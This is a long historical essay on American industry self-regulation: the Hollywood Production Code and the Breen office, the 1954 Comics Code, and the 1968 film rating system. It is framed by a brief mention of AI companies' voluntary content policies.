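# Hollywood's Production Code, the Comics Code and media ratings: industry self-regulation to avert law, and the comparison with AI companies

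## How Hollywood came to police its own films, 1915 to 1934

Self-regulation means that an industry writes and enforces its own rules without a law requiring it to. Industries tend to adopt it when critics accuse them of harming the public, often children, and legislators draft bills. The companies offer to restrain themselves, and the legislators hold back if the offer looks good enough. The companies keep control of the rules and avoid a different set in every state, and the legislators get restrictions they don't have to write, defend in court or pay for. American film, comics, music, television and video game companies all made some version of this bargain during the twentieth century. AI companies now publish content policies and safety commitments while legislatures debate binding rules, so the older cases offer some evidence of how well such promises hold up.

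Hollywood made the best known of these bargains. In 1930 the studios adopted a list of moral rules, the Production Code. Historians still disagree about how much it restrained anyone in its first four years. For about twenty years after 1934, a major studio could not release a film until an office that the studios jointly maintained had approved it under the Code.

### Censor boards and the courts

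Film censorship in the United States began locally. Chicago set up the first city board in 1907, and Pennsylvania, Ohio, Kansas and Maryland created state boards between 1911 and 1916, according to a history published by Flinders University Library. In Ohio, distributors had to submit each film and pay a fee before any cinema could show it, and the board approved only films it judged "moral, educational or amusing and harmless."

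The Mutual Film Corporation, a distributor based in Detroit, challenged the Ohio law. Its Supreme Court brief devoted 51 of its 63 pages to free speech, according to a count by the historian Clayton Koppes given in *Show Stoppers*, a study of film censorship as a business matter. The Court ruled against the company unanimously. In *Mutual Film Corporation v. Industrial Commission of Ohio*, Justice Joseph McKenna (1915) called the showing of films "a business pure and simple" and no part of the press. He conceded that films could carry ideas, but answered that theatres and circuses could too, and states already licensed those. He also thought films more capable of evil because they were so attractive and because men, women and children watched them together. The ruling interpreted the free speech clause of Ohio's constitution, but in practice it left films open to censorship before release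 anywhere in the country until the Court reversed its position in 1952.

By the early 1920s, seven of the 48 states had censorship boards. Film historian Richard Maltby's *The Production Code and the Hays Office* reports that these boards and the city boards together covered territory that supplied more than 60 percent of the industry's domestic sales. A studio that wanted to show a film nationwide had to satisfy all of them.

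British film companies had faced a similar threat a few years earlier. A 1909 law required cinemas to hold a licence from the local authority, because nitrate film caught fire easily. A court ruled the next year that the authorities could also consider matters other than safety. With outside censorship looming, according to The Independent, the industry set up its own British Board of Film Censors (now the BBFC) in 1912. The board began with two examiners and two certificates, U and A, and charged distributors a fee for each rating. Local authorities kept their legal powers.

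American companies tried the same thing with less success. The National Board of Censorship, founded in 1909, did not stop states from creating their own boards. In 1921 the industry's trade association published "Thirteen Points" on film content, but New York still passed a censorship law. The association collapsed soon afterwards.

### Will Hays and the first lists

Newspapers in 1921 and 1922 were full of Hollywood scandal, especially the murder of the director William Desmond Taylor and the trials of the comedian Fatty Arbuckle over a woman's death. In 1922 alone, 22 state legislatures considered censorship bills, according to Digital History's *Film Censorship*. That year the major companies founded a trade association, the Motion Picture Producers and Distributors of America, and hired Will Hays to run it. Hays was Postmaster General and a Presbyterian elder, and had organized President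 Harding's election campaign. People soon called the association the Hays Office.

The Flinders University Library history gives more weight to antitrust law than to the scandals. In August 1921 the Federal Trade Commission charged Famous Players-Lasky, the leading studio, with monopolizing the cinemas that showed new films first. The big companies made films, distributed them and owned many of the best cinemas. They also required independent cinema owners to rent films in packages, often unseen, a practice called block booking. A law or court order that broke up this arrangement would have cost them far more than any censor's cuts, so they could concede a good deal on content to avoid it.

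Hays's first test came in Massachusetts, where the legislature had passed a censorship law in 1921 and opponents had forced a popular vote on it. According to Koppes, the association spent an estimated $150,000 on the campaign, had cinema employees telephone their friends, and sent lines of cars with placards past the polling stations. It also circulated a misleading pamphlet that it later had to destroy. On 7 November 1922 voters rejected the law by 553,173 to 208,252, according to the Massachusetts Secretary of State. No state passed a major film censorship law after that. Hays had no content rules to offer at the time, so the result owed more to the campaign, and perhaps to the voters' own views, than to any self-restraint by the studios.

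From 1924 the Motion Picture Producers and Distributors of America vetted books and plays before studios adapted them. In 1927 a committee under Irving Thalberg, the head of production at MGM, compiled a list based on the cuts that state and foreign censors usually made. The association's *The Don'ts and Be Carefuls* (1927) has 11 subjects that members would not film, among them the illegal drug traffic, ridicule of the clergy, and sexual relationships between white and black people. Another 25 called for special care, including the use of the flag, surgical operations and "first-night scenes." Colonel Jason Joy, who ran the association's Studio Relations Committee in Hollywood, could only advise studios. His best argument was that they wasted money by shooting scenes that censors would remove.

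### The Code of 1930

Sound made that argument stronger. Silent films were easy to cut, but with early sound equipment a cut threw the picture out of sync with the dialogue. Producers wanted firmer guidance about what would pass. They also wanted more freedom, since Thalberg thought that characters could now "delicately" discuss things that silent films had to avoid. Meanwhile the Protestant press was attacking Hays, sometimes in openly anti-Semitic terms, and independent cinema owners who hated block booking joined in. They told their neighbours that the big companies forced them to show indecent films, and asked for federal regulation.

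Two very different drafts resulted. Thalberg's began from the claim that films exist to entertain and that people exaggerate their moral influence. Martin Quigley, a Catholic who published a trade paper for cinema owners, recruited a Jesuit priest, Daniel Lord, to write the other. Maltby points out that Thalberg was thinking of the adults who filled the big first-run cinemas, which brought in 70 percent of revenue, while Lord was thinking of children in small towns and neighbourhood cinemas.

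The text that the Motion Picture Producers and Distributors of America published on 31 March 1930 was a compromise, with three general principles at its head:

1. No film shall lower the moral standards of those who see it, so the audience's sympathy must never go to crime, wrongdoing, evil or sin.
2. Films shall present correct standards of life, subject only to the requirements of drama and entertainment.
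3. Films shall not ridicule natural or human law, nor create sympathy for breaking it.

The particular rules that follow mostly elaborate the 1927 list. A film could include a murder, but not in a way that might inspire imitation, and it could not justify revenge in a modern setting. It could include adultery if the plot needed it and the adultery did not look attractive. Liquor could appear only where plot or character required it. Ministers of religion could not be comic characters or villains. The Code's only requirement for bedrooms was "good taste and delicacy." Hollywood films famously gave married couples single beds, but Maltby notes that this was to satisfy the British Board of Film Censors.

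Lord put his moral argument in a separate paper of "Reasons," which the association left out of the 1930 publication. In it he argued that a film should have less latitude than a novel on the same subject. A book describes events on a cold page, he wrote, while a film shows them with apparently living people. He added that audiences carry their affection for the stars over to the characters, and that large crowds resist suggestion less than small ones. Most important, a publisher could aim a book at one class of reader, but cinemas sold tickets to everyone, "the mature and the immature, the self-respecting and the criminal."

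That last argument depended on how the studios chose to do business. British cinemas already reserved some films for adults. The American companies had borrowed heavily to build enormous cinemas (Warner Bros. owed $113 million in 1930) and, as Koppes argues, needed the largest possible crowd for every picture. Lord thought "Adults Only" showings in ordinary cinemas were only partly effective, but he suggested that special theatres for adults might provide an outlet for films unsuitable for general release. The industry did not sort films by audience until it introduced ratings in 1968, nearly four decades later.

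### Why the Code did not bind

The association kept its enforcement procedure secret, and critics would have found much to attack in it. Studios could choose whether to send their scripts to Joy's committee. By October 1930 Warner Bros. was sending neither scripts nor finished films. If Joy objected to a finished film, the company that had made it was responsible for changing it. If the company disagreed, the dispute went to a "jury" of the heads of production at the member studios.

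According to Koppes, the jury usually sided with the studio because each juror knew that he might be the next to appeal and would then need his colleagues' votes. In December 1932 it heard the case of Paramount's *A Farewell to Arms*, adapted from Hemingway's novel, and accepted the defence that the quality of the book excused a technical breach of the Code.

The Depression made studios more tempted to break the Code. Weekly attendance fell from about 80 million in 1930 to 55 million in 1933, and by then all of the five biggest companies except MGM's parent were losing money. A shocking film made quick money in big-city cinemas, and its studio kept the profit while the public blamed the whole industry. Koppes compares this to the usual problem with a cartel, in which every member gains if all keep to the agreement but each gains more by cheating. When MGM made *Red-Headed Woman*, a comedy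 whose heroine sleeps her way to wealth and goes unpunished, Joy worried that other studios would try to top it. In September 1932 he counted 24 films about illicit sex among the 111 then in production. When Hays complained about "sex pictures," the executive Joe Schenck replied that producers would sooner abandon the Code than obey it strictly, even if every state set up a censor.

Stories like these gave rise to the popular idea of a lawless "pre-Code" Hollywood, which Maltby (2003) calls a myth in *More Sinned Against than Sinning*. The association's files show officials negotiating over film after film and growing stricter each year. In September 1931 the association made script submission compulsory, let Joy's committee appeal the jury's decisions to the association's board, and banned new gangster films. The makers of *Scarface* had to rework it four times. The case for lawlessness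 also rested for years on about 25 films, roughly one percent of Hollywood's output from 1930 to 1934. It seems that the Code shaped most films in these years, but that a studio determined to get round it often could.

### What changed in 1934

By the end of 1932 nearly forty religious and educational organizations had called for federal regulation of films. In 1933 the journalist Henry James Forman published a lurid digest of the Payne Fund studies, a large research programme on children and the movies. The studies themselves were much more guarded, finding that films mostly reinforced values viewers already held. Franklin Roosevelt had just taken office, and nobody in Hollywood knew how far his plans for controlling industry would go. On 5 March 1933 Hays got his board to sign a pledge of higher standards, and his staff, who had once recommended changes, began telling studios that material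 was "inadmissible".

The final push came from inside Hays's office. By August 1933, Joseph Breen, a Catholic publicity man whom Hays had brought to Hollywood, was in effect running the review of films. He also wrote constantly to Quigley and to prominent Jesuits about how to force the studios to give in, and his letters were full of anti-Semitic abuse of the producers. In April 1934 the Catholic bishops announced the Legion of Decency, whose members pledged to stay away from indecent films. The one large boycott took place in Philadelphia, where Warner Bros., the most stubborn of the studios, owned many cinemas. Maltby cites reports of a 40 percent drop in receipts there, while Koppes gives 15 to 20 percent, mainly at neighbourhood cinemas. Koppes doubts that the Church could have kept up a national boycott for long, but the studios were too deep in debt to risk one.

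On 13 June the association's board met in an emergency session, renamed the review office the Production Code Administration (PCA) and put Breen in charge. The resolution at the end of the Motion Picture Producers and Distributors of America's *A Code to Govern the Making of Motion and Talking Pictures* (1934) sets out the new procedure. A producer submitted the script in confidence, and the PCA told him where it broke the Code or was likely to cause offence. He then submitted the finished film before the laboratory made prints. The PCA had to specify any violation in writing, and the company could not release the film until it had made the changes. With the jury gone, a producer could appeal only to the association's board in New York, and few producers tried and fewer won. The company executives there thought Hollywood needed reining in, and Hays was present to speak for the industry as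 a whole.

An approved film carried a seal on every print, and the member companies agreed not to distribute or release anything without one. At the bishops' request the board added a fine of $25,000 for violations. The association never collected it, and Maltby thinks that collecting it would probably have broken the antitrust laws. The seal had force because the major companies' cinema chains took between 50 and 80 percent of box-office revenue, although they held only about 20 percent of American theatres. A producer without a seal could still look for independent cinemas, but he would have had great trouble recovering his costs from them. In a 1944 foreword to its pamphlet, the Motion Picture Producers and Distributors of America described the system as purely voluntary, and added that all the major companies and 99 percent of the others used it.

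Paramount's *It Ain't No Sin*, with Mae West, went through review just as the rules were changing. Breen rejected it on 2 June, and within four days the studio had re-edited it heavily enough to satisfy him. But Quigley did not want a Mae West film with that title to be the first product of a reformed Hollywood, and on 22 June the New York state censors rejected it. Paramount revised the film again, and it received its seal in mid-August as *Belle of the Nineties*. According to Maltby, the changes made after New York's rejection were much milder than those of early June. Over the summer the studio mainly gained a safer title and some distance from the crisis.

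Once the system was established, most of the work happened at the script stage. In August 1939 Breen read a draft of what became *His Girl Friday*. He wanted to remove the word "lousy" and any hint that one character was a prostitute. He also warned that British censors would refuse an insane character and that newspapermen might take offence at their portrayal. Five days later he met the producer and the director, Howard Hawks. The madman became "a confused soul" and the drunken reporters disappeared. Breen had no formal power to reject a script, but a studio that ignored him risked having to reshoot the film.

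### The two periods compared

The change in July 1934 is about as close as this history comes to a natural experiment. The Code's wording hardly changed, the same companies belonged to the same association, and Breen had already been running the reviews for almost a year. The differences were that the jury was gone and the companies had agreed to release no film without a seal. In August, Breen reported that the share of acceptable scripts was the largest he had ever seen. Studios stopped submitting their riskier projects, and MGM had to drop its plan to film *The Postman Always Rings Twice*.

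But other things were changing too. RKO's *Little Women*, released in November 1933, had shown that a respectable literary film could make money, and the studios had planned their next round of classics before the crisis of summer 1934. Attendance was recovering, so they had less need to shock. Hays had taken a stricter line since March 1933, and most of the studios were cooperating with Breen by March 1934. The industry also had reasons to exaggerate its break with the old system, because making that system look worse made the reform more convincing and weakened the case for a federal law.

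The jury of producers that excused *A Farewell to Arms* in December 1932 rejected one of MGM's Tarzan films in April 1934, the month the bishops announced the Legion. The producers were still judging one another's work under the old procedure, but this time they enforced the Code. Fear of the boycott and of Congress probably caused much of the change that people later credited to the seal. The seal's effect is easier to see after 1934, when the public alarm had faded and the studios, despite occasional resistance, kept accepting Breen's decisions.

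## The view that the codes were private censorship

Breen's decisions had no legal force, and critics of the Production Code think that made them harder to fight. The First Amendment restrains governments, so a trade association can ban whatever its members agree to ban. A censorship law has to pass a legislature in public, and its opponents can campaign against it, as they did in Massachusetts in 1922, or ask a judge to strike it down. A producer whose film the PCA rejected could appeal only to the association's own board. An industry's largest companies also tend to write its rules, and may write them to suit themselves. The First Amendment Encyclopedia's *Comic Book Censorship, 1948-1955* treats the "voluntary" film and broadcasting codes as indirect control that worked alongside the government's own.

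This argument is weaker for films, because states could and did ban them before release until the Supreme Court limited that power in 1952. The PCA therefore often forbade things that a legislature could have forbidden too. But the PCA could stop a film for most of the country while it was still a script, whereas a state board could stop it only in its own state, and usually after it had been made.

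### What the Code kept off the screen

The 1930 Code, reproduced in TVCrit's *The Motion Picture Production Code of 1930 (Hays Code)*, keeps the 1927 list's ban on interracial sex under the name "miscegenation." It also forbids "sex perversion or any inference to it," which covered homosexuality. In Lillian Hellman's play *The Children's Hour*, a pupil accuses two teachers of being lovers. In the 1936 film version, *These Three*, the pupil instead accuses one teacher of sleeping with the other's fiancé. The association dropped the ban on interracial relationships in December 1956 and allowed discreet treatment of homosexuality in October 1961, in two of the many revisions collected on the website DHWritings.

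Breen also stopped or softened films on subjects the Code did not mention. He turned down *Stevedore*, about white people's mistreatment of black people and an attempted lynching, because he thought the subject inflammatory. He recommended Fritz Lang's *Fury* as proof that a film could treat lynching powerfully "without including the racial angle," although nearly all American lynchings were racial crimes. In 1936 Warner Bros. proposed *Black Legion*, based on a real terrorist group in the Midwest that hated Catholics, Jews and black people. Breen rejected the first treatment because his office did not approve stories about racial and religious prejudice. The finished film left those subjects out. Jewish organizations were also urging the studios to avoid provocative films. The film history text *Brno Lecture 6*, which quotes Breen's letters, leaves open whether Warner Bros. shared the organizations'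 caution or had commercial reasons.

MGM's plan to film *It Can't Happen Here*, Sinclair Lewis's 1935 novel about a fascist dictatorship in the United States, ended without a formal ruling. MGM bought the rights and spent a reputed $200,000 on preparations, according to Time. In December 1935 Breen asked Louis B. Mayer, the head of the studio, whether "the industry as an industry" wanted to sponsor such a picture. On 31 January 1936 he warned Mayer that most foreign countries would reject it and that American censor boards would pass it only after long negotiations. MGM dropped the film within weeks.

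Lewis said that Hays had banned the film for fear of boycotts abroad, according to the newspaper report *American Novel*. Hays denied this, and in *Banning of a Film*, another report from that month, MGM's spokesman blamed the cost of the script. A rabbi, William Fineshriber, claimed that he had persuaded MGM and the PCA to abandon the film because he thought Jews should avoid public attention at such a dangerous time. *Brno Lecture 6* finds MGM's business explanation broadly accurate. The studio stood to lose $200,000 if it stopped, but if it went ahead, Germany and Italy would almost certainly shut out all its films.

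Terry Ramsaye, who edited a film trade paper, thought MGM's decision to drop *It Can't Happen Here* no more significant than a meat company's dropping a brand of ham. His better argument was that a reader who dislikes a novel blames the novelist, while an annoyed filmgoer blames "the damned movies." The 13 state legislatures then in session were considering 48 bills that affected the industry, most of them hostile. Meanwhile the Federal Theatre Project, a government relief programme, was preparing to stage Lewis's own version in about twenty cities. MGM revived its film in 1939 and shelved it again on the eve of production, according to Boxoffice's *A Haze Settles Over Americanism Trend*. This time it argued that the public did not want "propaganda" films. A campaigner quoted in JTA's *Film Company Criticized for Dropping "It Can't Happen Here"* responded by pointing to the success of Warner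 Bros.' *Confessions of a Nazi Spy*.

By then some of the association's own staff agreed with the critics. Ray Norr, its chief lobbyist in Washington, wrote in January 1939 that self-regulation had "degenerated into political censorship." Breen had answered similar complaints by saying that his job had never been only to enforce the Code, and that he was less like a judge than like a lawyer advising a client.

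An antitrust suit forced the association to change. In July 1938 the Justice Department charged that the major companies used the Code to keep controversial subjects off the screen, which held back smaller companies that might have competed by trying something new. Hays's assistant Francis Harmon then proposed separating the Code's binding rules from Breen's advice. In January 1938 Breen had rejected a story called "The Gentleman from Montana" because it showed lobbyists controlling the Senate. A year later he called Frank Capra's script from the same material "a grand yarn," and it became *Mr. Smith Goes to Washington*. Capra's version may have portrayed democracy more favorably, but the industry now also had a legal reason to permit political films.

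### The dispute over Nazi Germany

Two books published in 2013 disagree about how far the studios went to please Hitler's government. Ben Urwand's *The Collaboration* describes a bargain in which the studios changed scripts, cut scenes and cancelled anti-Nazi films at the request of Georg Gyssling, the German consul in Los Angeles, and in return kept selling films in Germany. Urwand's publisher promoted this as "active collaboration" rather than self-censorship, according to the Los Angeles Review of Books' *Competition over Collaboration*. Thomas Doherty's *Hollywood and Hitler, 1933-1939* also finds that the studios avoided the subject of Nazism to protect their sales. But in a passage quoted by The Millions, Doherty judges Hollywood "no worse than the rest of American culture" in its failure of nerve.

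The Nation's *Hollywood, Hitler and Harvard* sets out the main objections to Urwand. Jewish defence organizations had asked the studios not to make anti-Nazi films, fearing that Americans would blame Jews for pushing the country into war. The studios also made cuts for the British, the French and the Japanese. Doherty shows that Breen demanded changes more insistently than Gyssling did, often without prompting from the consul. Breen relied on the Code's "National Feelings" clause, which required films to represent other nations' people and institutions "fairly" (as reprinted in Film Daily, 1945). Urwand answers that the Hays Office belonged to the studios, so its decisions were theirs. The historian Richard Evans, who reviewed the manuscript for Harvard University Press, stood by the book, but most of the film historians who commented thought it overstated its case.

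The word "collaboration" does seem too strong for companies that gave way to almost everyone. But Doherty's account supports the argument about private censorship more strongly than Urwand's does. Urwand describes a foreign government bullying the studios, while in Doherty's account the studios' own office did much of the suppressing, under a clause that sounded like a matter of courtesy.

### The defence from local censorship

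Defenders reply that state and city censorship boards would have cut these films anyway. A studio that satisfied Breen early could avoid many later cuts, which might damage the story in a different place for each board. Breen's staff knew what the boards objected to and often suggested ways to keep a scene. Breen also argued that a trade association had to stop any one company from making a profitable film that would provoke laws against the whole industry.

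This defence has some merit, although the PCA's approval did not bind any board. New York rejected Mae West's 1934 film after Breen had accepted it, and studios kept making cuts for Chicago and Kansas City. The defence is stronger for some subjects than for others. Boards would probably have cut a frank sex scene whatever Breen did, but it is much less clear that they would have stopped every film about racial prejudice, and people in the 41 states without a board might have seen those films uncut.

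### Wertham and the Senate

Comics publishers had firmer legal protection than film companies. In *Winters v. New York* (1948), the Supreme Court struck down a state law against crime publications as too vague. By 1954 publishers were selling about 1.2 billion comic books a year at ten cents each, mostly to children, according to the Library of Congress (2022). A trade association had issued a code in 1948, but only a third of publishers subscribed.

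The best-known critic of comics was Fredric Wertham, a New York psychiatrist. In *Seduction of the Innocent*, published in spring 1954, he argued that children copied the crimes they read about and grew used to violence. He told the Senate that superhero comics gave children "phantasies of sadistic joy" at seeing others punished, as quoted in HeinOnline's *Censorship and the Comics Code Authority* (2025). A Senate committee had sent questionnaires to officials, child guidance experts and publishers in 1950, and most of those who answered rejected a link between comics and crime, according to *The Fifth Horseman* (2013), a thesis chapter on the federal investigations.

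Wertham's papers became widely available to researchers in 2010. In *Seducing the Innocent*, Tilley (2012) compared them with his book and found that he had changed children's ages and words and left out other explanations for their behaviour. The University of Illinois News Bureau's article on her research, *BAM! WAP! KA-POW!*, describes several cases. Wertham presented a 13-year-old on probation for sexual abuse as a devotee of Batman, but his notes show that the boy preferred Superman and crime and war comics, and that the other boy involved had previously assaulted him. Wertham divided the statements of one 15-year-old, Carlisle, among five different boys, and omitted his remark that films had taught him about robbery. He also blamed comics for the truancy of a girl he had never met, without mentioning her reading disability or her gang.

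Tilley's findings make the book's case histories worthless as evidence, but they cannot show that comics were harmless. Wertham also doesn't deserve all the blame for the Code. *The Eye Is the Window for the Soul* (Ash, 2025) traces a much wider campaign by Catholic groups, local decency committees and others. Wertham had asked for a law against selling comics to children, which would have let adults keep buying horror stories, and he dismissed the publishers' code as a publicity stunt.

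A Senate subcommittee held hearings in New York in April and June 1954. William Gaines, the publisher of EC Comics, testified that a cover showing a severed head and a bloody axe was in good taste for a horror comic, and the New York Times reported his testimony on its front page. The subcommittee later warned that if self-regulation failed, "other ways and means" would be found.

### The Comics Code and EC

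Gaines called the publishers together to organize a defence, including research into whether comics caused delinquency. The nine who came first voted to ban the words "crime," "horror" and "terror" from titles, which would have eliminated his best sellers, and he walked out. This account comes from *"Operation Clean-Up" and After* (2013), another chapter of the same thesis. In September 1954 the publishers founded the Comics Magazine Association of America, and in October they adopted the Comics Code. Charles Murphy, the New York magistrate they hired to run it, had said that in nine years on the bench he had never heard anyone blame comics for a child's crime.

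The Comics Code, reprinted in History Matters' *Good Shall Triumph over Evil*, had 41 provisions. Good had to triumph over evil "in every instance." Publishers could not show vampires, werewolves or the walking dead, make divorce look desirable, or depict police officers, judges and government officials in a way that created disrespect for authority. A further clause prohibited anything else "contrary to the spirit and intent of the code." A court following *Winters* would have been unlikely to accept a criminal law worded like that clause, and a law protecting officials from disrespect would have been even harder to defend.

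Murphy and five reviewers read every story before it went to print. In their early months they reviewed 285 titles, rejected 126 stories and had artists redraw 5,656 panels, most often to make women's figures less prominent. Approved comics carried a seal on the cover.

The comics historian Amy Kiste Nyberg calls the wholesalers the Code's enforcement arm. They delivered comics and other magazines to newsstands, which made them gatekeepers, businesses between producer and customer that can refuse to carry a product. They refused EC's comics that lacked the seal, although the association's president had predicted that distributors would not block such comics because doing so might be illegal. Gaines, EC's publisher, had already cancelled his horror and crime titles, at a cost he put at $250,000 a year. He joined the association around the end of 1954 because he thought he would otherwise have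 to close.

Wholesalers made an exception for Dell, the biggest publisher, which had sold 435 million comics in 1953 and refused to join because it considered its own standards higher. Dell's comics were mild, so its size may not have been the only reason for the exception. Still, EC could not ignore the Code as Dell did.

EC's last quarrel with Murphy was over "Judgment Day," a 1953 story EC wanted to reprint. An astronaut visits a planet of robots and refuses to admit it to a galactic empire because the robots are segregated by colour. In the final panel he takes off his helmet, and the reader sees that he is black. Al Feldstein, who wrote the story, recalled in a 1996 book quoted by Popverse that Murphy told him, "It can't be a Black man." Nyberg has found at least three other accounts of the dispute. Gaines said that Murphy objected to sweat on the astronaut's face, under the rule against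 ridiculing a race, and backed down when Gaines threatened to sue. In another account, EC printed the story with the seal but without approval. EC's business manager said that Murphy's religious beliefs made him object to robots that could think.

Feldstein, Gaines and the manager all worked for EC and were unlikely to be generous to Murphy. The story did appear, in an issue dated January–February 1956. Gaines had resigned from the association in October 1955, and he closed his comics line and focused on *Mad*, which did not need the seal because it was a magazine.

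### How much damage the Code did

Estimates of the fall in comic titles vary widely. The thesis chapter on the clean-up counts 364 in July 1954 and 293 in May 1956, a drop of about a fifth. Kristin Moore, in *Illustrated, Incitive, and Indecent*, cites research by Shawna Kidman that puts the fall at two thirds, from around 600 monthly titles to around 200. The web history *Newsstand Period 1922* gives 650 in 1954 and 300 in 1955. These sources probably counted different things, since some comics came out every month and others less often. The trade magazine Printers' Ink estimated that monthly sales also fell, from a peak of 90 million copies in 1953 to 40 million at the end of 1955.

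The market was already in trouble before the Code. By September 1952 newsstands had about 500 titles to choose from, and one publisher that dropped its comics that year blamed the glut. Television took some readers. The collapse of American News Company, a giant magazine distributor, did further harm, but it came in 1957, too late to explain most of these losses. The Code's most direct effect was the loss of 35 titles, about half the net fall in the lowest estimate. Publishers dropped them before the rules were in force, because Murphy had made the cancellation of horror comics a condition of taking the job. The Code, the bad publicity and the new state laws all arrived within months of each other, so nobody can say with much confidence how much each contributed to the rest of the fall.

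State laws weaken the claim that the Comics Code kept government out. Congress left the content of comics to the industry, but by July 1955 New York and twelve other states had banned or restricted crime, horror or sex comics. North Dakota's law made the private code a guide to criminal law by recommending that police and judges consider the Code and its stamp when deciding whether a comic was obscene.

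### How the film code lost its hold

The Production Code depended on the major companies' cinemas. In *United States v. Paramount Pictures* (1948), an antitrust case the Justice Department had begun ten years earlier, the Supreme Court found that the companies had illegally fixed ticket prices and forced cinemas to take films in blocks. Over the next decade, the five companies that owned large cinema chains split them off. Independent cinema owners who needed films to show had much less reason to care whether a film had the Code's seal.

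The legal threat weakened too. New York had withdrawn permission to show *The Miracle*, an Italian film about a peasant woman who believes Saint Joseph has made her pregnant, because it considered the film sacrilegious. In *Burstyn v. Wilson* (1952), the Supreme Court sided with the distributor and gave films First Amendment protection, abandoning its 1915 view. State censorship boards survived, but they had fewer grounds for banning films.

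Otto Preminger's comedy *The Moon Is Blue* tested both changes in 1953. The PCA refused it a seal because its characters talked too lightly about seduction and virginity. United Artists, which owned no cinema chain, released it anyway and made a good profit. Kansas, Maryland and Ohio banned the film, so state censorship was still a threat. It succeeded because enough cinemas elsewhere would show it, which suggests that the studios' loss of control over cinemas hurt the Code sooner than *Burstyn* did.

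United Artists did the same in 1955 with *The Man with the Golden Arm*, about a heroin addict, and the association relaxed its rule on drugs the next year. Later it began granting exemptions on appeal, approving *The Pawnbroker* in 1965 despite its nudity and *Who's Afraid of Virginia Woolf?* in 1966 despite its language. In September 1966 it rewrote the Code so thoroughly that DHWritings could not match the new text to earlier versions. That December MGM, a member of the association, released Michelangelo Antonioni's *Blow-Up* without a seal through a subsidiary, and the film was a hit. The association replaced the Code with age ratings in 1968.

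### Why the Comics Code lasted longer

The Comics Code long outlived the campaign that produced it. Senator Estes Kefauver, who had questioned Gaines in 1954, said in 1956 that the situation had improved. A few states passed new laws into the 1960s, but the national alarm was over. Publishers kept submitting their comics because wholesalers still wanted the seal.

In 1971 Marvel published a Spider-Man story about drug abuse without the Comics Code seal. Stan Lee wrote the story at the request of a federal health department. The association's files, as Nyberg reports them, make its publication look more like a negotiation than the act of defiance Lee often described. Marvel asked for permission and the association refused, but the request led it to review the Code. Members drafted a looser version in December 1970 and agreed that it would take effect on 1 February. They met that day to reprimand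 Marvel, which promised to use the seal on everything after the Spider-Man issues. The new Code allowed vampires and werewolves again and relaxed the rules on crime. After the dispute, the association added a section on drugs.

Marvel's three issues reached newsstands without a seal, so wholesalers were evidently willing to make exceptions for a big publisher. Small publishers needed another route and found it in specialist comic shops. The shops' distributors took orders directly from them and did not require Code approval. New companies could now sell comics for adults, and even the association's members set up separate lines that bypassed review. In the 1980s DC threatened to drop the seal, calling the 1971 Code an embarrassment, and won broader guidelines in 1989.

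As ordinary retailers stopped selling comics, the seal lost most of its commercial value. Marvel left in 2001 and introduced its own ratings. DC dropped the seal in January 2011 and Archie, the last publisher to use it, soon followed.

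## The view that ratings inform parents and keep government out

Jack Valenti, a former aide to President Johnson, took over the film association in 1966. He soon spent three hours arguing with the head of Warner Bros. about the dialogue of *Who's Afraid of Virginia Woolf?* They took out "screw" and left in "hump the hostess." In *How It All Began*, Valenti recalled thinking that grown men should not be discussing such matters, and that the Production Code had "the odious smell of censorship." In 1968 he replaced it with a rating system, in which a board labels films by the ages they suit but does not ban any.

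Valenti said in 2004 that a director is "free to make any movie he wants to make," though children may not be able to see it (quoted in MPAA's *G Is for Golden*, 2018). He argued that ratings warn parents in advance and leave the decision to them, because only they know how mature their child is. If that satisfies parents, legislators have less reason to step in. The Entertainment Software Rating Board (ESRB), which has rated video games since 1994, likewise describes its main job as helping parents "make informed choices about the games their families play."

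In his Senate testimony, *The film industry's voluntary movie rating system and why it has endured*, Valenti (2001) reported that 81 percent of parents with children under 13 found the ratings useful. That figure came from the industry's annual survey, but a separate government survey had found 80 percent satisfied. Valenti was arguing against a bill to fine companies that marketed adult-rated products to children. Only producers who had their films rated could break such a law, so he expected producers to stop submitting films rather than risk fines of $11,000 a day for each violation, and parents to lose the information as a result.

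### Two rulings in April 1968

On 22 April 1968 the Supreme Court decided two cases about children. Sam Ginsberg, who ran a stationery shop and lunch counter on Long Island, had sold "girlie" magazines to a 16-year-old boy. The magazines were legal to sell to adults, but in *Ginsberg v. New York* the Court upheld his conviction, ruling that a state could keep sexual material from under-17s to support parents and to protect children's welfare.

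The other case came from Dallas, where a board of nine unpaid members classified films as suitable or unsuitable for under-16s. The board found the comedy *Viva Maria* unsuitable without giving reasons, and the trial judge agreed, saying that "two or three features" looked unsuitable to him. In *Interstate Circuit, Inc. v. City of Dallas* (1968), the Supreme Court struck down the city's ordinance because it left terms such as "sexual promiscuity" undefined. Justice Thurgood Marshall warned that producers who could not tell what such a rule meant might film "nothing but the innocuous." He noted that other places were reportedly using the Dallas ordinance as a model.

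Together, the rulings allowed cities to keep children out of films that adults could watch, provided the cities defined their terms. A studio might then have faced different age limits in every city. CARA's *The Movie Rating System* (2010), the rating board's handbook, describes the choice as one between a return to government censorship and a system that everyone in the business could accept. Valenti held more than 100 hours of meetings with cinema owners, film-makers, critics and churches, and the ratings began on 1 November 1968. The cinema owners' association agreed to turn away children who were too young, so the new system, like the old one, depended on cinemas.

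The rating system did not quickly end state and local film censorship. Maryland kept its board until 1981 and Dallas until 1993. Distributors repeatedly went to court to overturn the Dallas board's "not suitable" decisions, so judges deserve some of the credit that the association gives to its ratings.

### How a film gets its rating

Eight to thirteen parents sit on the rating board. They live in Los Angeles while they serve and have no ties to the film industry. Except for the chair and three senior raters, they must have a child between 5 and 15 when they start. They watch each film together, and each one votes for the rating they think most American parents would choose before any discussion begins. They then agree on a rating and a phrase to explain it, such as "intense depiction of very bad weather" for *Twister*.

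Some of the rules are mechanical. A film that shows any drug use gets at least a PG-13, as does one that uses one of the harsher sexual swearwords once. A second use means an R unless two thirds of the raters think parents would accept it.

A company that dislikes its rating can cut the film and submit it again. It can also appeal to a second board, made up mostly of cinema owners and distributors, which can change a rating only if two thirds of its members find it "clearly erroneous." Companies outside the association may release a film unrated. By September 2018 the ratings board had rated 29,791 films, and companies had won 165 of 428 appeals, according to the MPAA. The association takes the small number of appeals as a sign that film-makers accept the system. But the figures probably miss most of the disagreements, because some directors have contracts that require a particular rating,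 and cutting a scene is easier than persuading two thirds of the appeals board.

The original ratings were G, M (later PG), R and X. In 1984 parents complained about *Indiana Jones and the Temple of Doom*, a PG film in which a priest pulls a beating heart out of a man's chest. Its director, Steven Spielberg, suggested a rating between PG and R, and Valenti introduced PG-13 within months.

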